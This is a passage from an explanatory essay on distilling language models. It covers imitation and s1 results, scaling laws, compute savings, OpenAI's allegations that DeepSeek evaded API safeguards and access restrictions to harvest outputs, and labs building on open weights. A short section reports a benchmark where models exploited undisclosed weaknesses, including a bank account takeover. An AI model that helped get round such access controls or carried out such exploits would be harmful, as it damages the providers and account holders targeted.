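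The improvement did not appear on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, where the copies did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Training on more data from the same mixture didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers who lacked specialist knowledge or had little time to check often missed the errors in a confident and tidy answer.

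In a less noticed part of the study, Gudibande and colleagues also trained copies on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. This worked much better than training on broad conversations, which had lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 15. Training on the short questions and answers raised it from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31.

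### A thousand examples

In the s1 experiment, from January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to train a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 hard questions from 16 sources, such as mathematics competitions and university exams, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then cut the set to 1,000.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" first removed badly formatted examples. Next, it dropped any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, since it was probably too easy. Finally, it sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remaining 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

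Training on Gemini's reasoning traces raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% with a technique that didn't involve the teacher. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistakes. Gemini itself scored 60.0%. A follow-up version trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's performed better than the first version.

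The choice of examples seemed to matter more than the number. Training on a random 1,000 examples gave an AIME score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. These differences are noisy because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The researchers estimated that the true effect of using the full set could range from a 13-point loss to a 20-point gain.

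### Why the results differ

The studies are easier to compare if one asks how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

The table applies this to the published scores. The shares for the R1 students are approximate because their starting score is again that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The s1 row leaves out the "Wait" trick.

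| Student and training data | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, broad ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | none |
| LLaMA 13B, 6,000 similar questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Qwen 32B, 1,000 Gemini traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
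| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The results contradict each other much less than the headlines do. Distillation worked in every case where the training data resembled the test, including in 2023, and failed when the data was a general mixture and the test covered something specific.

Much of the difference between these findings therefore comes from how broadly the models were tested. Muennighoff and colleagues used three benchmarks, all made up of mathematics or science problems with definite answers, and trained mostly on similar problems. DeepSeek's published results for its distilled models cover mathematics, science and programming, but not the factual recall or open-ended requests on which it tested R1. Had Gudibande and colleagues tested only on Natural Questions, and trained only on similar questions, they might have concluded that imitation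 was promising.

The two studies also used different base models, LLaMA in 2023 and Qwen in 2025. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already has. Muennighoff and colleagues explain their success similarly. They suggest that Qwen had probably seen large amounts of reasoning in pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples "activated" an ability it already had. On this view, both studies found the same thing, and their results differed because LLaMA had less ability to activate than Qwen.

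The s1 experiment supports this explanation, because the student improved enormously even though only 53.6% of Gemini's 1,000 solutions were correct. It can hardly have learned the answers, so it probably learned a way of working. However, the experiment did not test this hypothesis against alternatives. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same s1 model, goes further, describing the result as revealing that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights.

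What a student model is taught also matters. It can pick up a habit such as checking an answer by a second method from a few examples, because the habit is useful on thousands of problems. Facts don't generalise like that, so learning who sang one song won't help a model with the next. Reasoning traces are full of reusable habits, while the chat answers of 2023 mostly offered facts and a tone of voice.

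This suggests that a rival's outputs help a lab most when it already has a strong base model and wants a particular skill. They are a poor substitute for pre-training. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all had strong base models by 2025, so the pessimism of 2023 doesn't apply to them.

### When a teacher saves compute

None of these experiments compares distillation with spending the same compute on ordinary training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple made this comparison for pre-training in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and looked for a formula to predict how good a student would be.

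They measured quality by the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. With ordinary training, the loss follows a well-established pattern:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. $E$ is a lower limit on the loss, which exists because text is never fully predictable. The part in brackets shrinks as the model and its training set grow. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss is just as predictable once the teacher's loss is included. The teacher's size and training set affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

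The main result of "Distillation Scaling Laws" is that distillation beats ordinary training for the same compute only under two conditions. First, the compute used to train the student must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up, and with enough data or compute, distillation never gives a lower loss. Second, the teacher must already exist or have uses beyond training one student.

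The importance of an existing teacher follows from simple accounting. Suppose it costs $C_T$ to train the teacher and $C_S$ to train each student, and that $n$ students share the teacher. Ignoring the cost of running the teacher, each student really costs

$$C_S + \frac{C_T}{n}.$$

A lab that trains a teacher to produce a single student ($n = 1$) would have done better to train the student in the ordinary way. If a lab makes a whole family of small models, the teacher's cost per student becomes small. A lab that uses a rival's model pays only for the outputs, not $C_T$. A fast follower therefore gains the most from distillation, particularly if it is short of compute for the size of model it wants.

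Busbridge and colleagues found that as a teacher model improves, its predictions become harder for the student to match. Past some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This effect, known as the capacity gap, may be one reason adding a strong model's outputs sometimes harms the model a lab is training.

This study is a weak guide to the Chinese cases, however. The students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities, which a closed model's API does not provide. The study used English web pages and measured loss rather than skill at mathematics or programming, and even its largest models were small by frontier standards. The accounting still applies, and so, probably, does the general point that a teacher helps less as the student's own training grows.

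### How large is the saving?

The compute multiplier is the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. We can estimate it roughly for distillation by comparing a distilled model with a larger ordinary model that has the same score. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 matches Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 21 times as many parameters. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller model would have used 21 times less pre-training compute. On GPQA, the smallest distilled model that matches Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 7 billion parameters, so under the same assumption the reduction is less than fivefold. Both figures overstate the effect of distillation, because the two small base models had extra mathematics training that contributed to their scores.

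Epoch AI finds the same pattern in the Qwen models distilled from R1, with a larger difference between the tests. It estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considers the size of this difference suspicious. A lab can get a good MATH score with very little compute, but that doesn't mean it can cut the compute needed for a generally capable model by nearly as much.

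For broad capability, Epoch AI looks at two other cases. One is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. The bound applies only to that recipe, and it is uncertain, because the rival models may also have learned from stronger teachers, as many models do. If they did, the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

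The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from its larger ones. Epoch AI thinks they could have several times fewer parameters, judging by how fast they run. They do only slightly worse on benchmarks, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But votes are the kind of evidence that misled people about the ChatGPT copies in 2023, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

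From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but not tenfold. That seems reasonable, though the evidence is thin. The cases use different measures (parameters in one, tokens in another), and it isn't clear how either translates into compute. Epoch AI also warns that labs may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

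The models distilled from R1 also had at most 70 billion parameters and were catching up with models already behind the frontier, so the multiplier could be quite different for a lab training a frontier-sized model. It is probably smaller, because such a lab also has to pay for large-scale reinforcement learning.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. The training set for R1's student models had 4.3 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, according to Interconnects. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks it would have been very reasonable to make that set ten times larger. Even then, it would be far smaller than the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3.

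### Can a student pass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues thought the target model's capabilities roughly capped what imitation could achieve. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 similarly claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on select benchmarks.

A model trained on another model's outputs can outperform it, and DeepSeek's record of R1's development contains a small example. The intermediate version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples solved 74.0% of AIME problems. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on those examples and the general ones, and the new model solved 78.1% before any further reinforcement learning. It was also slightly better than its teacher on LiveCodeBench, though slightly worse on MATH-500.

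Filtering is a likely explanation. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in one attempt out of four. A lab that can check answers keeps the successful attempt and throws away the other three. The student then learns from a teacher that seems never to fail, and imitates the teacher's best work instead of its average. The extra information comes from the check and not from the teacher. (Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students end up with a lower loss than their teachers, without any filtering of this sort.)

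American labs rely on the same possibility, as when Claude Sonnet moved ahead of the larger Claude Opus. According to Lambert, they also keep some models for internal use only, to generate training data for the ones they sell. The best model on the market may therefore have been trained on the outputs of an unreleased one.

A student model can also keep improving after distillation through its own reinforcement learning. If it does, or if it learns from several teachers with different strengths, its ability isn't limited to that of any single teacher.

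*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a Chinese model has passed an American teacher. Lebovic compared Zhipu's GLM 5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ten hacking scenarios, including taking over an account at a major American bank. A model got full marks if it found and exploited the weakness without help. The weaknesses were not public, so neither company could have trained its model on the answers. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, which Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat.

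If these models did learn from Opus 4.6, the result is good evidence against the memorandum's claim that distilled models match the original only on select benchmarks. But Lebovic repeats others' allegation of distillation without offering evidence for it. If GLM 5.1 learned little or nothing from Opus 4.6, the comparison doesn't show how distilled models perform against their originals. Ten scenarios in one field are also a small sample, and Opus may have lost points for things it could do but declined to do because of its safety training.

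Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 both beat GLM 5.1 on Lebovic's tests, and he does not claim that Chinese models had taken the lead. He also notes that the previous large Qwen model had done badly on his tests despite good public benchmark scores, as one would expect from the memorandum.

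## OpenAI's distillation allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek distilled the small R1 models from its own model, R1. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models without permission in developing R1 itself. The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders have seen neither OpenAI's account records nor DeepSeek's training data.

### The first claims

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled American models began with V3 in December 2024 and intensified after R1 came out, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, the Taipei Times reported, citing Bloomberg. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of that evidence.

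At this point, the public knew that the two companies were investigating and that a senior official found the evidence persuasive, but did not know what the evidence was.

### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. It said DeepSeek staff had worked under aliases and bought dozens of accounts, paying through a network of international banking channels to hide their identities. The committee made the finding after meeting with US industry leaders, who said they had "high confidence" in it.

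The committee also quoted a letter from OpenAI, which is still the most specific public statement about R1. OpenAI made four claims:

1. DeepSeek employees got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract "reasoning outputs".
2. Some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases match the behaviour of OpenAI's models.
3. DeepSeek employees used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
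4. DeepSeek "likely" also used leading open-source models to make synthetic data.

In the quoted passage, OpenAI wrote that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, without stating outright that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The passage also omits which OpenAI models were involved, when this happened, and how much text DeepSeek obtained. "Reasoning outputs" could mean o1's hidden traces, the summaries that OpenAI showed to users, or ordinary worked solutions from GPT-4o. Some of these would have been much more useful to DeepSeek than others.

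Politicians and advocates have repeated the charge with more confidence than the original evidence supports. The relevant heading in the House report refers to "potential" unauthorised distillation, but the committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says flatly that DeepSeek trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. In written testimony for an April 2026 hearing of the same committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek used a distillation attack to create R1. These statements seem to rest largely on what the same few companies told the committee, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

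DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the report, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a new memo on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI said it had "observed" accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said it "knows" that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models automatically. The Taipei Times reports that OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

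Other parts of the memo are inferences. OpenAI can see requests arriving, but it can't see what happens to the answers on DeepSeek's computers. Unless it has evidence it has not described, it is inferring that the code was for distillation, that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, and that DeepSeek was training R1's successor this way. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), the memo also said that Chinese model providers and university labs were using OpenAI's models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. That wording doesn't establish what anyone did with the outputs.

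Even the observations depend on OpenAI having linked the accounts to the right people. It may well have done so, since companies can compare payment details, email addresses and network traffic, but press reports on the memo don't explain how OpenAI made the link. Bloomberg also words the claim a little more cautiously than Reuters, reporting that an internal review "suggests" DeepSeek's involvement.

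The new material also concerns "ongoing" efforts, a year after R1's release. It adds to the evidence that DeepSeek staff wanted OpenAI's outputs, but reveals little about how DeepSeek built the original R1. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". DeepSeek again did not immediately comment. In the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude.

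OpenAI has a commercial interest in how Congress sees these allegations, because DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid ones. That interest is a reason to want more than a summary of OpenAI's observations, though it doesn't suggest that OpenAI invented them.

### How strong the public evidence is

The account and network records are the strongest evidence because they concern what particular people did. If OpenAI describes the records correctly, DeepSeek employees disguised their access and used software to collect outputs.

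Some of this behaviour has other possible explanations. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so anyone there has to hide their location to use them for any purpose. AI labs also query rival models to test their own. DeepSeek's published results for R1 include Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. Anyone running it would write code to send a large number of R1's answers to an OpenAI model for grading. But benchmarking would not explain the alleged use of OpenAI models to filter and transform training data. This is probably the most damaging of OpenAI's claims, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the logs, any sample prompts or a count of the requests.

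Similarities of style are weaker evidence. OpenAI is best placed to spot them, since only it can compare R1's reasoning with o1's raw traces, but they can arise without illicit access. OpenAI published a few of o1's chains of thought in September 2024, which anyone could imitate. Reinforcement learning may also produce similar habits in different models. Partway through training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of reasoning to imitate.

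DeepSeek also chose much of R1's style deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, which is one reason DeepSeek had people and V3 rewrite its traces before training R1 on them. DeepSeek says that the vivid reasoning in R1 mainly reflects these choices. (It doesn't follow that the choices owed nothing to o1.)

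A classifier that compares texts from many models can show which known model R1 most resembles, but not how the resemblance came about. Even proof that R1 copied another model's style would be weak evidence that it copied that model's abilities, as the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 showed. The same caution applies to some developers' claims, reported in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), that DeepSeek's mid-2025 update of R1 drew on Google's Gemini.

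The weakest evidence is also the most widely shared online. After V3 came out, users posted conversations in which it identified itself as ChatGPT. By then the web contained a lot of ChatGPT output, including many passages that identified it by name. A model trained on such text could easily learn to associate AI assistants with the name ChatGPT, even if its developer had never used OpenAI's services.

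A model giving its correct name doesn't rule out distillation either. R1's fine-tuning data included examples about the model's own identity, which are an easy way to stop a model from misidentifying itself, whatever else it was trained on.

### What DeepSeek denies

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models.

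In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says that V3-Base's training data came "exclusively" from plain web pages and e-books, and that it added no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training.

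These statements cover V3-Base's pre-training and R1's reasoning examples. The table compares them with OpenAI's claims.

| OpenAI's claim | DeepSeek's published account | Does DeepSeek deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees extracted reasoning outputs | R1's reasoning examples came from its own models | It denies that R1 copied such examples, but doesn't say whether employees collected any |
| R1's reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's models | DeepSeek designed the style, and the web contains OpenAI text | It gives another explanation |
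| Employees used OpenAI models to grade answers and process data | Programs checked most reasoning answers, and V3 judged others | Not directly |
| Employees disguised their access and automated collection (2026) | None in the paper, which came out earlier | No |

According to the supplement, DeepSeek used its own models at each grading step where OpenAI's might have been useful. V3 compared pairs of answers to produce 66,000 examples for the model that scored helpfulness. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, to avoid favouring whichever came first. V3 also checked some of the reasoning answers that a simple program could not check, and an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote programs to generate test cases for coding problems. If this description is complete, OpenAI's claim about grading must refer to other work, but DeepSeek does not say that it is complete.

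A denial about reasoning examples also doesn't cover the roughly 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. R1 inherited part of these from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 says that V2.5 wrote the answers to such general requests and that people checked them, but this doesn't settle what V2.5 was trained on.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. This is hard to reconcile with the word "exclusively" unless the suppliers provided e-books or the datasets went into later stages of training. Data from a supplier can also contain text written by OpenAI's models without the buyer's knowledge.

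Peer review made DeepSeek put its denial on the record, but the referees could not audit the training data. The company has released R1's weights and some data samples, not the training set, so they had to judge whether its account was plausible. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. He thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the training method was good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That standard is fair for a scientific paper but would not settle an accusation of cheating. The essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* introduces a critical commentary that objects, among other things, to how little the R1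 paper discloses about its training data.

### The US agencies' list of models

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI endorsed the charge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek distilled 12 named American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models".

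Most of this is impossible for the original R1 and V3. The table shows each of DeepSeek's main releases in these two model lines next to the listed American models that had come out since the previous release.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed US models released since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | none |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
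| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the same day) |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | none |

The table omits two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has never released models under exactly those names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So at most three of the 12 models existed when R1 came out.

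The agencies may have meant to include later versions, which would explain much of the list. The Gemini 2.5 previews, for example, came out early enough to be used for R1-0528, the update that some developers suspected of drawing on Gemini. But GPT-5 came out only two weeks before V3.1, which left very little time to collect outputs, train on them and release the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could realistically have contributed only to V3.2, in December.

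This reading also conflicts with the advisory's dates. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by mid-2025. Elsewhere in the passage, the agencies clearly mean the original models, since they describe R1 as "released in early 2025" and cite the original V3 technical report when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading. They may have merged evidence about several years and models into one sentence. The passage is unreliable on which outputs went into which model.

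The agencies' list of models doesn't include o1, whose reasoning DeepSeek supposedly needed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only listed models that certainly predate R1, and neither is a reasoning model. The agencies also list the capabilities DeepSeek allegedly distilled, including legal work, creative writing, coaching and agentic functions (carrying out tasks with tools). They mention drafts written with chain-of-thought reasoning, but not mathematics or competitive programming, the fields in which R1 improved most on V3, although they do list mathematics for Moonshot.

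The list may be incomplete, and the agencies may have kept better evidence secret. But the published passage fits a campaign to improve DeepSeek's later, general-purpose assistants better than it fits the theory that R1 learned to reason from o1.

### Did DeepSeek use the outputs, and did they matter?

DeepSeek did use text from OpenAI's models, at least in that V3-Base's web training data included some. Whether employees also fed outputs from OpenAI accounts into training is a separate question. OpenAI has made specific claims about grading and filtering, and DeepSeek has not denied them despite good opportunities to do so. It therefore seems more likely than not that OpenAI's models helped prepare data for some DeepSeek model. The case that R1 learned from o1's reasoning traces is much weaker, since DeepSeek has explicitly denied it and OpenAI has not claimed it in its published statements.

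OpenAI's terms prohibit more than copying reasoning traces. The version in the House report bars customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from extracting data by automated means. On a natural reading, the first rule covers using an OpenAI model to grade a competitor's training answers, even if none of the OpenAI model's text ends up in the training set. DeepSeek could therefore be telling the truth about R1's reasoning examples and still have broken the terms. The terms govern the use of OpenAI's services, so they don't cover collecting ChatGPT's answers from public pages on other websites.

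A breach of terms of use is not necessarily theft. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes the violations that US labs have reported as contractual. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, adds that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The House report calls the practice "unlawful" and "stealing", but the rule it quotes in support is OpenAI's terms of use.

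It is still unclear how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI. DeepSeek published scores for each stage of R1's development, which help narrow down where outside assistance could have improved the model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After fine-tuning V3-Base on the first few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
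| After more reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning V3-Base on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero reached almost the same mathematics score as the finished R1 without any fine-tuning examples. R1's first few thousand fine-tuning examples are an obvious place to slip in another company's reasoning traces, but the model trained on them did far worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. Training on good copies of o1's reasoning would probably have produced a better score, since the s1 experiment raised a much smaller model's AIME score by 23 points with only 1,000 examples.

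On open-ended requests, by contrast, most of R1's improvement came after the R1-Zero stage, so borrowed answers or grades could have helped much more. The agencies' list also emphasises these kinds of skill.

OpenAI's text could also have helped through pre-training, because some of the worked reasoning in V3-Base's training data may have come from OpenAI's models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before OpenAI announced o1, so that model's training data is very unlikely to have contained o1's outputs. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it, the model still performed much better than Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, so the method doesn't depend on leaked o1 traces, at least in a small model. Text from older OpenAI models could still have contributed, but every lab that trains on the recent web, including OpenAI's American competitors, gets some of that text.

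DeepSeek reported the stage-by-stage scores itself. Anyone can download R1-Zero and R1 and test them, but the weights don't reveal what the models were trained on. Successful replications are the best outside check, and they support DeepSeek on the narrow point that its method works without a stronger teacher. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely. That seems right for the original R1. OpenAI's outputs may have improved R1's general answers, but the public evidence gives little reason to think they account for its mathematical ability.

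## Open weights as a starting point for other labs

The dispute over R1 concerns closed models, which DeepSeek could reach only through OpenAI's services. Labs can also gain capability from open models, which anyone can download without disguised accounts. A lab can copy an open model's design and train its own parameters, as Moonshot AI did with DeepSeek-V3. It can save more work by starting from the trained parameters, or it can train its own model on the open model's outputs.

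### Kimi K2's debt to DeepSeek-V3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, less than seven months after DeepSeek released V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so each token uses only a small part of the model's parameters. K2 also uses V3's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, compares the two designs.

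| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts, used for every token | 1 | 1 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Experts sorted into groups | yes | no |

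The similarity was deliberate. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained on the Chinese site Zhihu that the company had tested many other architectures before training K2 and none had beaten V3's. Because K2 was already going to be larger than V3 and use a new training algorithm, Moonshot didn't want to risk an unproven architecture as well. It kept V3's structure and changed only the settings in the last four rows.

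The extra experts made training more efficient. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, models with K2's ratio of 48 experts for each one chosen needed about 13% less compute to reach a given loss than models with V3's ratio of 32. Halving the attention heads from 128 to 64 reduced the computation needed to run K2. Keeping 128 heads would have required 83% more computation on a text of 128,000 tokens, and in Moonshot's tests doubling the heads improved the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

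The borrowed design also caused a problem. Moonshot's training algorithm, Muon, learns more from each token than the usual one, AdamW, but it can make attention scores (which determine how much one token draws on another) grow out of control. In one mid-sized trial they passed 1,000. A standard remedy doesn't work with MLA, so Moonshot invented its own, QK-Clip. When the largest score $S$ in an attention head exceeds a limit $\tau$, the basic version multiplies both sets of weights that produce the score by

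$$\sqrt{\tau / S}.$$

K2's limit was 100. If a score reached 400, the fix would halve the weights in each set, and since the score depends on their product, it would fall back to 100. With this fix, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

Although Moonshot started from V3's design, it still ran its own architecture experiments and did its own pre-training. K2's pre-training took about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual estimate, only slightly less than V3's. Moonshot mainly gained confidence that an expensive full-size run would work. Liu's team also adopted DeepSeek's published scheme for spreading the experts across many chips, which gave it a tested way to run the finished model. These savings are real but hard to express as a compute multiplier.

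Moonshot has continued to borrow from DeepSeek while developing more of its models' design itself. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69.

### What the weights add

A lab that starts from published weights also skips pre-training. The best-documented example is Composer 2, which the American AI coding company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three possible starting points, all Chinese: K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 scored highest on questions about programming libraries, with 83% against 79% for GLM-5 and 69% for V3.2. V3.2 was better at predicting Cursor's private code, but K2.5 was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor then trained K2.5 further on code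 and used reinforcement learning on tasks resembling its users' real work.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same weights, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. Skipping pre-training therefore saved Cursor surprisingly little. Paying for Moonshot's training run as well would have raised its compute bill by about a third for Composer 2 and 18% for Composer 2.5.

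But it leaves out the experiments behind K2.5. If final runs take the same share of compute spending at Moonshot as at MiniMax or Zhipu, repeating all of that work would have made Composer 2 cost 2.5 to 3.7 times as much. This is a rough estimate because it assumes Cursor would have needed all of Moonshot's experiments, and it ignores Cursor's own.

The saving is much larger for a company that adds less training. Harvey, an American legal AI company backed by OpenAI, describes its Tenet model as Kimi K3 with further training for long legal tasks. Harvey says the further training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). Pre-training V3 took about as long on 2,048 older, slower chips. Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet and so has an interest in its success, reports that Tenet completes nearly twice as many tasks as K3 on a legal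 benchmark, at $5.92 per task compared with $5.62 for K3.

Published weights save a company nearly all the work of training if it wants a specialised version of an existing model, but they save less the more training it does itself. The company also has to accept the original developer's choice of model size and design. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

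### From Llama to Kimi

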